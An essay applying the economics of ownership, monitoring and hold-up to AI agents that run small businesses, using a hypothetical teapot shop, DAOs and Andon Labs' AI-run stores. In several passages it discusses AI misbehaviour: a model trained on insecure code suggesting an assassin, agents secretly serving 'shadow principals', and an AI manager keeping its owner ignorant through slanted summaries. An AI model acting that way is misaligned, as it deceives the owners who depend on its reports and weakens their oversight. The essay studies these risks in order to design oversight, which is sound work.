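# Who holds residual control when an AI agent manages an organization

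## The question and the terms it needs

Residual control is the right to decide how an organization uses its money and assets when no contract, rule or instruction has already settled the matter. Economists introduced the term in the 1980s while trying to define ownership. It now matters for artificial intelligence because a few companies let an AI agent make their day-to-day decisions, and nobody can write instructions in advance for every decision a manager will face.

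Suppose a woman owns a company that owns a small online teapot shop. An AI agent runs the shop. The agent can pay bills from the company's bank account and log in to the suppliers' ordering sites and the shop's email. It works from a single page of instructions: make a profit, answer customers within a day, and spend no more than $2,000 on any one order. A freelance developer set this up and still has the administrator password. The AI model runs on the servers of a large technology company, which charges the shop a monthly fee.

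One night a pottery emails the shop an offer. It will take a fifth off the list price and supply no other online shop in the country if the shop buys teapots only from it for two years. It wants an answer by morning. The page of instructions doesn't cover exclusive deals. The spending limit doesn't settle the matter either, because each order would stay under $2,000 even if two years of orders came to $80,000.

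The owner has the formal right to decide because the company is hers, but in practice the agent will have answered before she wakes up unless someone has made that impossible. Adding "ask me when in doubt" to the agent's instructions would help only partly, because the agent would still judge whether it was in doubt.

The owner may also want to undo the agent's decision. Suppose the agent accepts the pottery's offer and cancels the standing orders with two other potteries, and the owner finds out on Friday. She can order the agent to back out and tell the bank to stop paying. But by then the pottery has turned another shop away, and it has an acceptance sent from her shop's email address. If a human employee had sent that email, the company's liability would depend on whether the employee had actual or apparent authority to send it. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) question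 how well such rules fit software that takes very general orders, and think new ones may be necessary. The owner still has the right to decide on Friday, but reversing the decision is harder than it would have been before the agent accepted.

### Gaps in contracts

The page of instructions is an incomplete contract, meaning that, like practically every real agreement, it does not cover every possible circumstance. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), a Nobel lecture, describes how Hart and his fellow economist Sanford Grossman tried in 1983 to explain why a firm would ever buy another firm when it could sign a contract with it. Authority did not explain the difference, because a customer with the right supply contract can tell a supplier how many units to send, much as an employer can tell an employee what to do. They made progress by assuming that the contract leaves things out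 and asking "who has the right to decide about the missing things?" They called this right the residual control right, and concluded that owning an asset means having it. The company owns the teapot shop's stock, domain name and customer list in this sense, so it decides what happens to them wherever it has not already promised something to somebody.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *Contract Theory* (2016), its lay summary of that year's economics prize, that if a contract cannot list what to do in every eventuality, it has to specify who decides when the parties disagree. The shop's page of instructions doesn't specify this, presumably because the owner thought it was obvious.

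By ownership, people usually mean both control and the residual claim, which is the right to what is left of an organization's income after it has paid its fixed obligations. Fama and Jensen (1983) point out in *Separation of Ownership and Control* that whoever holds this claim also bears the risk, because income varies and the promised payments mostly do not. In the shop, the owner holds the residual claim. If the exclusive deal turns out badly, she gets less, while the pottery, the bank and the technology company still get what the shop owes them, at least while it stays solvent. The agent doesn't gain or lose money whatever happens.

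Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, reserves the word "owner" for someone who has both rights. One reason to keep them together is that a person who controls a firm but has no claim on its earnings has little incentive to increase them. Nonprofits do separate the two, so in his terms they have no owners. But Hansmann's standard for control is low. He calls the shareholders of a large corporation its owners even though they may only elect the board and vote on matters such as a merger or dissolution, and may do even this so weakly that the managers in effect appoint themselves. By that standard, the woman with the teapot shop remains its owner even if she never looks at it again. This is a sensible use of the word, but it does little to identify who is running the shop.

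### The agent and the company behind it

Hadfield and Koh describe an AI agent as a system that can take a general instruction (they borrow the example "Go make $1 million"), form a complex plan by itself and carry it out, transacting with other parties along the way. An AI manager is an AI agent that makes an organization's day-to-day decisions and has access to its money, accounts and communications. The vendor is the company that trains and serves the model the AI manager runs on. In the teapot shop example, the vendor is the technology company that charges the monthly fee.

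The vendor is more than a supplier like the electricity company, because its choices in training the model may tip the decision, even though it has never heard of the pottery. Hadfield and Koh compare training a model to writing a contract. The developer cannot fully specify what it wants to reward, just as the parties to a contract cannot provide for everything, so nobody can be sure what the finished agent is optimizing. The shop therefore depends on two incomplete specifications, the owner's page and the vendor's training. Where the page doesn't cover a case, much of the agent's answer will come from dispositions the model acquired before the owner signed up.

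### Organizations that handed execution to software

Some organizations had software carry out the last step of their decisions well before AI agents could run a shop. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, keeps its rules and its treasury in programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and changes them by vote. The votes come with governance tokens, tradable units that anyone can buy anonymously. They often give their holders no legal claim on the DAO's income or assets.

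*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines the programs and documentation of 48 DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain, chosen in May 2024 from those with the largest treasuries. Half of them vote on the blockchain. Suppose that a token holder in one of these wants the treasury to pay a team of programmers. To submit the proposal, she normally needs a minimum amount of voting power, and in most DAOs with this rule she has to keep it until the end, or the proposal can lapse. A waiting period may follow, so that other holders have time to read the proposal and organize against it. Eleven of the DAOs set a waiting period of one to seven days, and eight set none. Holders then vote for or against, with a weight that depends on their tokens. The proposal passes if it has a majority and reaches the quorum, the minimum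 number of votes it needs to be valid.

After that, no officer has to sign anything. With few exceptions, anyone can call the function that checks the count. The program then typically moves the proposal into a timelock, a compulsory delay between approval and execution, during which people who dislike the decision can withdraw their money. When the delay ends, anyone can trigger execution, and the treasury pays the programmers. Nine of the DAOs with on-chain voting have no delay, and the others wait between one and three days. Eleven have also appointed a guardian, a person or group that can block or cancel a decision but cannot make one.

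The lending platform Aave requires a lead of 80,000 votes rather than a bare majority. Lido and Frax, two other financial DAOs, have a procedure in which only designated insiders may make proposals, and a proposal passes unless enough holders vote against it. An owner who tells her AI manager to go ahead with anything she has not vetoed by noon is using much the same procedure.

The other 24 DAOs vote on Snapshot, a free voting platform outside the blockchain, where votes do not take effect automatically. In nearly all of them, a small group of trusted people carries out the result using a shared wallet that pays out only when several of them sign. Pahari and colleagues note that these signers can block any proposal by not executing it. Close to half of the large DAOs in the sample therefore depend on a few people to carry out their votes.

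DAOs are relevant to AI managers because members of the on-chain kind have delegated execution to software and kept only a vote. Once a proposal passes, the program executes it, even if most members didn't notice the vote. The teapot shop's owner would be in a similar position if she let the agent sign and pay for everything and could only rewrite its instructions. DAO votes also leave a public record, unlike the dealings of most small businesses.

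The comparison is inexact in two ways. First, a DAO's program does not interpret anything. If a pottery made it an exclusive offer, it would do nothing until somebody submitted a proposal, whereas an AI manager would answer the email. The experience of DAOs is therefore better evidence about how people use a vote when a vote is all they have than about how software fills gaps. Second, token holders often lack a residual claim, so many of them are not owners in Hansmann's sense and may have less reason to keep watch than a woman whose own income is at stake.

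### Five powers

Calling someone the owner does not settle who is in control. It is more informative to ask who can do certain definite things, which one can usually find out from bank mandates, account settings and contracts. Five of them cover most of what an owner could want to do about a manager:

1. To release or block money. The agent in the shop can release it, up to $2,000 an order, and the owner can have the bank block it. Different people often have these two abilities. A DAO's guardian can stop a payment and cannot make one.
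2. To change the instructions. The owner can rewrite her page whenever she likes, but it is not the only thing that shapes the agent's conduct. Hadfield and Koh mention the filters, and the generally hidden system prompts (standing instructions that accompany the user's own), that modify what a model finally delivers. Where these are the vendor's, she may be unable to read them, let alone change them.
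3. To grant and revoke access, that is, passwords, keys and logins. In the shop this power lies with the freelance developer, whom no company document mentions. If he and the owner fell out, he could lock out both her and the agent.
4. To replace the model or switch it off. The owner can cancel her subscription, if she is ready to run the shop by hand the next morning. The vendor can withdraw the model or put a newer one in its place, in which case the shop has a new manager and the owner did not choose it.
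5. To sell or wind up the organization. Here the owner has the field to herself, since the shares are in her name. It is also the slowest of the five powers, and a drastic way of getting out of a contract for teapots.

The strength of each power depends on whether a person can use it alone and in time. A power is weaker than it looks if the owner needs the agent's help to use it, for example to find the contract or send the cancellation, or if it takes two weeks to exercise against a manager that acts in seconds. Somebody with all five powers would have residual control regardless of the formal documents. Usually, though, several parties each hold some of them, and who has residual control depends on the dispute. For the pottery's offer, access and money matter most, meaning whether the agent could send a binding acceptance without a second person and whether it could start paying. New instructions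 on Friday would be too late to affect this deal, but they could still apply to the next one.

### Practice in late 2026

AI agents now run a few small businesses that humans still legally own. Several of these businesses come from Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and let an agent named Luna do what it wanted there as long as it turned a profit. Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs the shop's two full-time workers (Fortune, 2026). For a café in Stockholm, the company used an agent that runs on Google's Gemini model, so the owner and the model's vendor are different firms. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent's short instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and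 work out the operational details.

In September 2026 Andon Labs launched Pion, a platform for businesses run this way. According to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report for the Russian technology site iXBT, a human sets the strategy and a system called Andonos divides the work among other models, which have email, a telephone, a browser and bank accounts. These models have everything the teapot shop's agent has, plus a telephone.

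It is harder to establish from outside how people and software divide the decisions in such a business. The San Francisco agent published an account, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, after a commenter asked for logs that would separate human decisions from the AI's. The agent described making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and wrote that it takes strategic uncertainties to "the Board". An AI manager's description of its own autonomy is weak evidence, and this account does not establish who would have noticed an uncertainty that the agent did not report.

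## What economic theory says about monitoring and residual claims

Economists studied owners who rely on their managers for information long before software could manage a business. Their two main remedies were to have someone monitor the manager or to give the manager a share of the profit. Profit sharing does little to motivate an AI manager, so more depends on whether the owner can and will monitor it.

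### Why a team needs a monitor

*Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (Alchian and Demsetz, 1972) starts with two men who lift heavy cargo into trucks. They lift every crate together, so counting the crates doesn't show how much of the lifting each man did. Suppose they split their earnings equally. If one man slacks and the pair earns $20 less, he loses only $10 but gets all the benefit of the easier work. His partner has the same incentive, so both will probably slack more than they would if they worked alone.

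Hiring someone keener doesn't solve this, because the newcomer faces the same temptation once he joins. Alchian and Demsetz propose that one person specialize in watching the others. This monitor observes who is working, assigns tasks, sets each worker's pay and replaces people who slack. But a monitor can slack too, and a supervisor for the monitor would need a supervisor of his own. They therefore let the monitor keep whatever is left after he pays everyone else. He then bears the losses from his own inattention, so nobody has to watch him.

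Alchian and Demsetz describe the owner of a firm as a monitor with a good reason to pay attention. He is a party to every worker's contract, can change one contract without touching the others, and can sell his position. They explain ownership by the difficulty of measuring who did what, whereas Hart later explained it by the gaps in contracts. Alchian and Demsetz also denied that an employer has any special authority. They compared telling an employee to type a letter to telling a grocer which brand of tuna to hand over. If either refuses, the employer or customer can end the relationship or go to court.

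A manager can judge dock workers' effort by watching them. Alchian and Demsetz thought watching worked much less well for a lawyer preparing a case, since an observer can't tell what he is thinking. They expected people whose work is hard to observe to form partnerships and share the profits instead of relying on monitoring, which gives each partner a reason to work when nobody is looking.

### What delegation costs

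Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, sympathized with the emphasis on monitoring but thought team production too narrow a reason for it. The same problem arises in a firm's contracts with suppliers, customers and lenders, even without team production. It arises whenever one person, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service that involves making some decisions. If both pursue their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal.

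"Theory of the Firm" (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) divides agency costs, the losses that arise when an agent's interests differ from the principal's, into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to observe and control the agent, including through budget limits and operating rules. Bonding costs are what the agent spends on guarantees to the principal, such as paying an outside auditor to confirm the accounts. The residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best, despite monitoring and bonding.

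It rarely pays to reduce the residual loss to zero. Suppose that a manager's poor choices cost a shop $500 a month, and that an accountant who charges $200 a month would catch enough of them to reduce the loss to $150. The owner should hire him, since her total agency cost would fall from $500 to $350. If a second accountant at the same price would reduce the loss from $150 to $50, she should accept the $150 loss, since he would save her only $100.

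Jensen and Meckling also show how the residual claim affects a manager's conduct. A manager who owns the whole firm pays the full dollar for every dollar he spends on a nicer office. If he sells 40% of the shares to outsiders, the same dollar costs him only 60 cents, so he will spend more. An AI manager has no use for a nicer office, so it lacks this reason to overspend, even though it owns nothing and would bear none of the cost.

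### Four steps of a decision

Fama and Jensen asked how organizations survive when the people who run them bear little of the risk. Their answer depends on dividing each decision into four steps:

1. Initiation: somebody generates a proposal for using resources or making a contract.
2. Ratification: somebody chooses which proposals to carry out.
3. Implementation: somebody executes the chosen proposal.
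4. Monitoring: somebody measures how well the decision-makers did, and rewards them accordingly.

In the teapot shop, the agent would initiate the exclusive deal by drafting a reply to the pottery, ratify it by deciding to send the reply, and implement it by cancelling the other standing orders. The owner would do the monitoring when she looked at the accounts on Friday. In a DAO with on-chain voting, a token holder initiates, the voters ratify and the program implements, but no one in particular is responsible for monitoring.

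Fama and Jensen use "decision management" for initiating and implementing decisions, which usually go together, and "decision control" for ratifying and monitoring them. Their central hypothesis is that when managers don't bear a major share of the financial consequences of their decisions, an organization will separate decision management from decision control, so that nobody has exclusive rights over both for the same decision.

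"Separation of Ownership and Control" (Fama and Jensen, 1983) bases its argument on specific information, meaning detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on. For example, a manager who deals with potteries every day is best placed to think of a deal and carry it out. Someone else can judge the finished proposal without learning everything that went into it, and a manager who needs another person's approval will find it harder to enrich himself at the owners' expense. Accountants apply the same principle when they advise that whoever bills the customers should not receive or record the payments.

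As evidence, Fama and Jensen point out that large corporations, big law and accounting partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits have little in common, but all have some kind of board at the top that can hire and fire senior managers and must approve important decisions. This is suggestive, but it shows more about formal arrangements than about practice, because a board that approves everything has ratification rights but little control.

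Small firms usually solve the problem in another way. When one or two people have all the relevant knowledge, it is wasteful to make someone else approve their decisions, so they take all four steps themselves and also hold the residual claim. Someone who runs their own corner shop, for example, has no separate owner to cheat. But the firm then has to choose its decision-makers partly for their wealth and willingness to bear risk.

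An AI-run shop is small, and the agent has most of the detailed knowledge, so the usual solution would be to let the agent decide everything and keep the profit. But the agent can't use the profit, so the shop has more in common with a small nonprofit. Fama and Jensen expect even tiny nonprofits to separate management from control, although combining them would be more efficient if misuse weren't a concern.

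The teapot shop has an advantage over a nonprofit because one person holds the whole residual claim. Fama and Jensen consider this case unusual. Control can be simple here because the owner can ratify and monitor the important decisions herself, but she presumably hired the agent to avoid that work.

Some other controls Fama and Jensen describe depend on human ambition. Colleagues notice each other's failings, and their careers benefit from a fair assessment. Outside directors want to be known as good overseers. An AI manager has no career, and its vendor's reputation depends on how the model performs for all its customers, so one badly run business would hardly affect that reputation.

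The right to withdraw money carries over better to an organization managed by an AI. In a mutual fund, any investor can redeem her shares on demand, which takes assets away from the managers without a vote or a takeover bid. She doesn't need to understand the managers' reasoning to do so. The same right would work against an AI that ran a fund if the fund held assets it could sell quickly and the AI didn't control withdrawals.

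### What survives when the manager is an AI

An organization could use an AI agent's instructions to promise it a tenth of the profits. The promise might change what the agent does, but it would work as an instruction and not as income. The residual claim could instead go to someone who does respond to money, such as the vendor. But a vendor with a tenth of one shop's profit would still have no reason to retrain a model that serves millions of other customers.

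The residual claim may be unnecessary. Hadfield and Koh note that most humans dislike work, whereas the designers of an AI agent can, at least ostensibly, choose a reward function that prevents shirking. There would then be no need for monitoring and enforcement, and the example of the two men and their truck would no longer apply. Firms could also grow much larger, since the difficulty of supervising people is one of the standard explanations for their limited size.

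But Hadfield and Koh also argue that opacity and poor alignment may make advanced AI systems harder for humans to control or work with. To show how unpredictable training can be, they cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write computer code with security flaws. The model then suggested that a user who had trouble with a spouse hire an assassin, which it hadn't done before this training. A vendor that tries to design an agent's preferences may therefore also give it some unintended ones.

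These two arguments are compatible because they concern different faults. Shirking is a failure of effort, which training can plausibly largely remove. A manager can also work hard and choose badly, for instance by tying the shop to one pottery for two years because the discount improves this quarter's profit. Alchian and Demsetz's monitor looks mainly for shirking. Jensen and Meckling's monitoring also covers bad choices, and that part would still be necessary if an AI manager never shirked.

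It is less clear whether an owner can do this second kind of monitoring. In one respect it is easier than with a human manager, because software can log every email and payment. The owner can see from the log what the agent did, but may also want to know why, and whether it would do the same with a larger sum. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives, monitoring or enforcement will be effective for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

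An AI manager is like Alchian and Demsetz's lawyer because watching either one work reveals little about what they are thinking. The lawyer's partners can rely on his share of the profits to motivate him, but the owner of an AI-run shop has no equivalent. The parallel would weaken if owners had reliable tools for reading a model's internal workings.

An owner could have a second AI system check the first. Hadfield and Koh think AI agents may be better than people at monitoring other agents that act very fast, but they also warn that copies of the same agent tend to make the same mistakes. If the shop's agent and its checker run on the same model, separate accounts and job titles may not provide the separation Fama and Jensen had in mind.

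A human may not be the best choice to have the final say. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong (2025) in which several decision-makers handle a yes-or-no question in turn, and each may correct an error or introduce a new one. The best order ranks them by the probability of correcting an error divided by the probability of introducing one, with the highest ratio last. A reviewer who corrects 60% of errors and spoils 5% of good decisions has a ratio of 12, so she should come after one who corrects 80% and spoils 10%, whose ratio is 8. Humans probably still belong at the end in many businesses, but better AI systems could reverse the order. The model covers honest mistakes but not reviewers whose aims differ from the owner's.

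Those aims may not even be the agent's own. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms or advertisers whose interests an agent serves while appearing to work only for its user. If the vendor of the shop's model had a commercial arrangement with the pottery, the owner could read every email and still not discover why the agent favored the offer.

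### How much an owner will check

An owner who can check her manager may still decide not to. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, an owner has formal authority to choose among projects that look alike at first. Some would do serious harm, so nobody wants to pick one at random.

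The owner studies the projects and learns what each would yield with probability E. The manager does the same and succeeds with probability e. If the owner is informed, she picks her favorite project, which yields B. If only the manager is informed, it recommends its own favorite, which yields her a share a of B on average. She approves it, because a·B is better than nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before the cost of her reading, the owner's expected payoff is

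E·B + (1 − E)·e·a·B.

Suppose the probability of knowing enough to decide is 0.1 for the owner (E) and 0.9 for the manager (e). The owner then makes 10% of the decisions on her own knowledge, and in 9% of cases neither party knows enough to act. In the remaining 81%, the manager in effect decides, although the owner could have overruled it.

Now let B be 100 and suppose that the owner considers reading more, so that E rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Her gain depends on how good the manager is:

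| Manager's alignment (a) | Manager's knowledge (e) | Payoff at E = 0.1 | Payoff at E = 0.2 | Gain from reading more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50.5 | 56.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 74.8 | 77.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 86.95 | 88.4 | 1.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 0.6 |

The owner gains less from checking a manager who seems better aligned or who knows more. She will read until the cost of a little more reading equals the gain from it, (1 − e·a)·B, where e is the manager's knowledge, a is the manager's apparent alignment, and B is her benefit from the best choice. For example, if reaching a probability E of finding that choice herself costs her 140·E², she will choose an E of 0.1 when a is 0.8, but only about 0.05 when a is 0.95.

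This is sensible as long as she is right about the manager. If she believes that a is 0.95 when it is really 0.5, she expects to gain 1.45 from additional reading that would actually gain her 5.5. Similarly, Stocker and Lehr argue that the better an agent serves its user, the more she trusts and depends on it, and the more vulnerable she is if it goes wrong.

An owner can't safely judge a manager by how rarely she overrules it. In the simple version of the model, suppose the manager has a project to propose for 90% of decisions. If the owner studies 10% of decisions and the two prefer the same project 80% of the time, she will overrule 1.8% of decisions. If she studies 2% and they prefer the same project 50% of the time, she will overrule only 0.9%, even though the manager is much worse. The share of proposals she would change among those she has studied would be more informative, since it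 is 20% in the first case and 50% in the second.

The problem gets worse with more decisions, because in Aghion and Tirole's model the owner's cost depends on the total attention she gives to all her subordinates. With the cost above and ten similar decisions instead of one, she would spread the same attention over all ten and be informed about each with a probability of only 0.01. Urgency has a similar effect, because every day she spends investigating delays the profit. If she trusts the manager enough, she will approve a short-lived opportunity without investigating it. The pottery that wants an answer by morning benefits from this, perhaps unintentionally.

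An owner also has a good reason to leave a human manager alone, because a manager who expects to be overruled will put less effort into finding good projects. When a is 0.8, the gain of 2.8 disappears if the extra checking reduces e from 0.9 to about 0.86. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best organizations keep their bosses somewhat overloaded, because a boss's promise not to interfere is credible when he has no time to do so.

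This reason is weaker for an AI manager. If it doesn't find work tiresome, it may search just as hard after its owner has rejected its last ten proposals, though this would have to be tested. In that case, the only argument against checking is the resources it takes. The model's basic version also assumes that the manager doesn't respond to money, which fits AI managers better than human ones. Aghion and Tirole assume this mainly to simplify the exposition. When they relax the assumption, a large enough bonus makes the manager recommend whatever the owner would like best, but a bonus can't have this effect on an AI agent.

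The model optimistically assumes that the manager's choice is never worse for the owner than doing nothing, which is why she approves proposals she doesn't understand. Suppose instead that 19 out of 20 proposals yield 95 and the twentieth loses 2,000. The average proposal then loses 9.75, and she should reject everything she hasn't studied. Aghion and Tirole mention a less drastic solution for cases where she can verify what the manager tells her. She can withhold approval until the manager has shown that its proposal isn't the harmful one. For example, the teapot shop's owner could insist on a clause that lets her leave the deal after 30 days, even if she doesn't understand the market for teapots.

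But she would need information she can trust, and much of it will come from the agent. In the model, a well-informed subordinate may prefer to keep his boss ignorant. With an e of 0.9, he benefits from helping her investigate only if her favorite project gives him more than 90% of what his own favorite would. An AI manager may or may not have such preferences about its own proposals. If it does, its summaries are a poor basis for checking those proposals.

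Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes continually adjusting an AI's authority as evidence about it accumulates. The organization follows a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from an independently validated source. If a shop's AI recommends ordering 500 teapots, the validated method recommends 300, and the AI's weight is 0.25, the shop orders 350. The weight depends on the AI's record and on what is at stake, and the AI's own statements of confidence don't count as proof of reliability. In simulations, this policy did better than five simpler ones except when the AI was persistently poor, in which case a rule that quickly fell back on the validated method did best. The approach is promising for order sizes and investment portfolios, but averaging doesn't work for all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to sign an exclusive contract, and many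 business decisions have no validated second recommendation to average with.

### Authority on loan

Aghion and Tirole assume that an owner can give away her formal authority, for example through a contract that gives an employee the irrevocable right to make a certain decision. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue instead that the boss of an organization can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so she only lends authority when she delegates it. To hand over a decision for good, she would have to sell that part of the business.

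A loan of authority can still be worth something to the subordinate if the boss has a reason not to take it back. For Baker and colleagues, that reason is the subordinate's future effort. If the boss promises to accept his proposals and then rejects one because it doesn't suit her, he will stop looking for good ones. She therefore keeps her promise as long as his future effort is worth more to her than getting her way today. She is more tempted to break it when she can see that a proposal is bad for her.

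An AI manager probably can't punish a broken promise in this way, so the owner can more easily take back a decision she has delegated. Doing so may still be expensive for other reasons. Aghion and Tirole consider the case where the manager acts without prior approval and the owner can reverse the decision afterwards at a cost. She will reverse it only if the improvement is worth more than the cost. If leaving the pottery's deal would cost the shop $3,000 and a better arrangement would bring in only $2,000, she will let the deal stand.

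Software can also make the loan of authority impossible to recall. Baker and colleagues were writing about organizations in which a boss can tell subordinates to stop carrying out a decision. Once a DAO's timelock has run out and the program has paid, no boss can cancel the payment. The same would be true if an AI manager alone held the keys to a company's blockchain wallet. The owner would still have formal authority over the money but would need the agent's cooperation to spend any of it.

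## What economic theory says about decisions no contract foresaw

An owner who needs somebody else's cooperation to run her business has to bargain for it, and will probably have to give up part of the business's earnings. One of the main economic theories of ownership starts from this problem. *The costs and benefits of ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) explains why it matters who makes the final decision in cases a contract doesn't cover, and Hart later developed the argument with the economist John Moore.

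The owner of an asset can keep using it if negotiations with a business partner fail, and the partner can't, so the owner can negotiate a better deal. Expecting that deal gives her more reason to spend time and money beforehand on making the business more valuable. Ownership therefore affects how much value the business creates as well as how that value is divided.

But Grossman and Hart point out that when one party buys residual rights, the other loses them. Suppose the shop bought the pottery. The pottery could no longer refuse an urgent order, so the shop could safely build its catalog around the pottery's designs. But the potter would now be an employee, with less reason to develop a new glaze because the shop would own it. Grossman and Hart conclude that one firm should buy another when gaining control raises the productivity of its own management by more than losing control lowers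 the productivity of the other firm's management.

### When the vendor can withdraw the model

The teapot shop's owner doesn't own the AI model that runs her shop. Suppose she could adapt the shop to the model by reorganizing the stockroom, rewriting the catalog and connecting the suppliers' ordering sites. This would cost her $70,000. It would yield $100,000 if the shop keeps the model and only $20,000 if it doesn't, so the work is worth doing if the shop keeps the model.

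Once she has spent the 70, she can't get it back, and the vendor can threaten to withdraw the model unless she pays more. An agreement is worth 80 to the two of them together, the difference between 100 and 20. If they split this equally, she ends up with her 20 plus half of 80, which is 60, less than the 70 she spent. If she expects this, she won't adapt the shop. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

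Now suppose she also controls a fallback model, perhaps one with published weights on a rented server, that would secure 80 of the 100. The vendor's model then adds only 20, and she keeps the 80 plus half of the 20, for a total of 90.

| | No fallback | Fallback she controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yield if the vendor withdraws the model | 20 | 80 |
| Yield if they agree | 100 | 100 |
| Owner's share after bargaining | 60 | 90 |
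| Owner's share minus her cost of 70 | −10 | 20 |
| Vendor's share if she invests | 40 | 10 |
| Does she invest? | No | Yes |

The fallback model is useful even if it never runs the shop, because the owner could switch to it, so she should be willing to pay up to 20 for it. It can be much worse than the vendor's model and still help her. With an equal split, any fallback that secures more than 40 gives her more than 70.

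The vendor also benefits from the fallback, since it gets 10 instead of nothing. It would do even better if it could credibly promise not to raise its price. At a fixed fee of 25, for example, the owner would keep 75 and invest. But this contract would also be incomplete, because the vendor could charge the agreed fee and still replace the model with a cheaper one or retrain it to handle suppliers differently. A clause covering every such change would be hard to write.

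One side's fallback can also be so good that the other side won't invest. Suppose the vendor had to spend 15 of its own to make the model good at selling teapots. It would do this for a share of 40 but not for a share of 10. This is the kind of distortion Grossman and Hart had in mind. A fallback that secured between 40 and 70 would leave both sides willing to invest. For a general-purpose model with millions of users, the vendor's investment hardly depends on one shop, so the owner's incentive matters more. The balance would be different for a vendor that built an AI manager for a single large client.

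The example simplifies how vendors behave. A large technology company is more likely to change its prices for everyone, or to retire a model for reasons unrelated to the shop, than to negotiate with a single teapot shop. The owner's problem is much the same, though, because she still risks losing most of what she spent. The example also assumes that the gain from an agreement is split equally. If she could get two-thirds of it, she would end up with about 73 and would invest even without a fallback.

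Competition between vendors could provide a fallback for free. If a rival's model could take over the next day and use everything she had built, the first vendor's threat would be weak. The danger is greatest when what she built works with only one model. Instructions in plain English are probably easy to move, but months of notes that the agent has stored in the vendor's own format may be harder.

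### Headquarters or the branch

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use the same theory in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* to ask whether AI will concentrate ownership. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. All three can make efforts that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. They then divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which they could have joined. The two managers can't do business with each other unless headquarters takes part.

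Two numbers describe the business:

- λ, the coordination multiplier, is how many times more a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés together than when it has only hers to work with. It is at least 1.
- α, local autonomy, is the fraction of that single-café yield that she could get with her café but without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort yields v when she works with headquarters and only her own café is available. The three parties can join in six orders. In two of them she joins last, when both cafés are already available no matter who owns them, so these orders don't affect the comparison. In one order she joins headquarters before the other manager arrives. Her hour then adds λv if headquarters owns both cafés, and v if she owns hers. In the remaining three orders she comes before headquarters, and her hour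 adds αv if she owns her café and nothing if she doesn't. Her reward for the hour, apart from the part that is the same either way, is therefore

λv/6 under central ownership, and v/6 + 3αv/6 under local ownership.

Central ownership gives a manager more reason to work if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If she could get a fifth of the yield by herself (α = 0.2), for example, joint direction must raise the productivity of her effort by more than 60% (λ > 1.6). Central ownership always gives headquarters more reason to invest, so it produces more value overall when λ is above the threshold. It can also produce more value below the threshold if headquarters' investment matters enough.

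Local knowledge can reverse the result. Suppose each café is useless without knowledge that only its manager has and can't pass on. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning the second café until the second manager joins. Central ownership no longer improves anyone's incentives, and it leaves the manager unable to earn anything on her own, so local ownership is better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a formal version of the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning fails because knowledge of particular times and places is scattered among many people.

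AI can make such knowledge transferable. Software can digitize records, learn from transcripts of what experienced workers do, and find patterns in sales data that no shopkeeper would notice. Once headquarters can own the knowledge together with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

AI also eases a limit on attention. If headquarters can keep track of only K of its N cafés, the threshold for identical cafés becomes

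λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For ten cafés and an α of 0.2, the threshold is about 2.5 if headquarters can follow five of them and about 1.2 if it can follow all ten.

Something like this happened in the 1980s, when the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each store when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said a store manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces in the other direction, including rare situations with little data, delays in communication, and laws or preferences that keep people in charge. They expect these forces to matter in a shrinking share of the economy. That forecast depends on AI continuing to improve at handling unusual cases, where residual control matters most.

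Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat AI mainly as a technology that moves and processes knowledge. None of the three parties who invest and bargain in their model is an AI, so the model doesn't show whether an AI manager should hold residual control. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, make AIs members of firms. In their example, each worker or AI has a coordination score c, and the most productive firm has 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 members. That firm has six members when the score is 0.75, and when the score is above 1, a bigger firm is always more productive per member. Their results concern firm size and the people firms employ, not the right to decide what nobody foresaw.

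The argument about knowledge still applies to the teapot shop. A human manager who quits takes what he knows about the potteries with him, but an AI manager's knowledge of the shop is in logs and files that can be copied. If the owner has them, she can give them to a replacement, and the manager has no hold over her. If they are on the vendor's servers and she can't export them, the vendor has the asset that makes the shop worth running, and her fallback model will secure much less than 80.

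### Websites that refuse the agent

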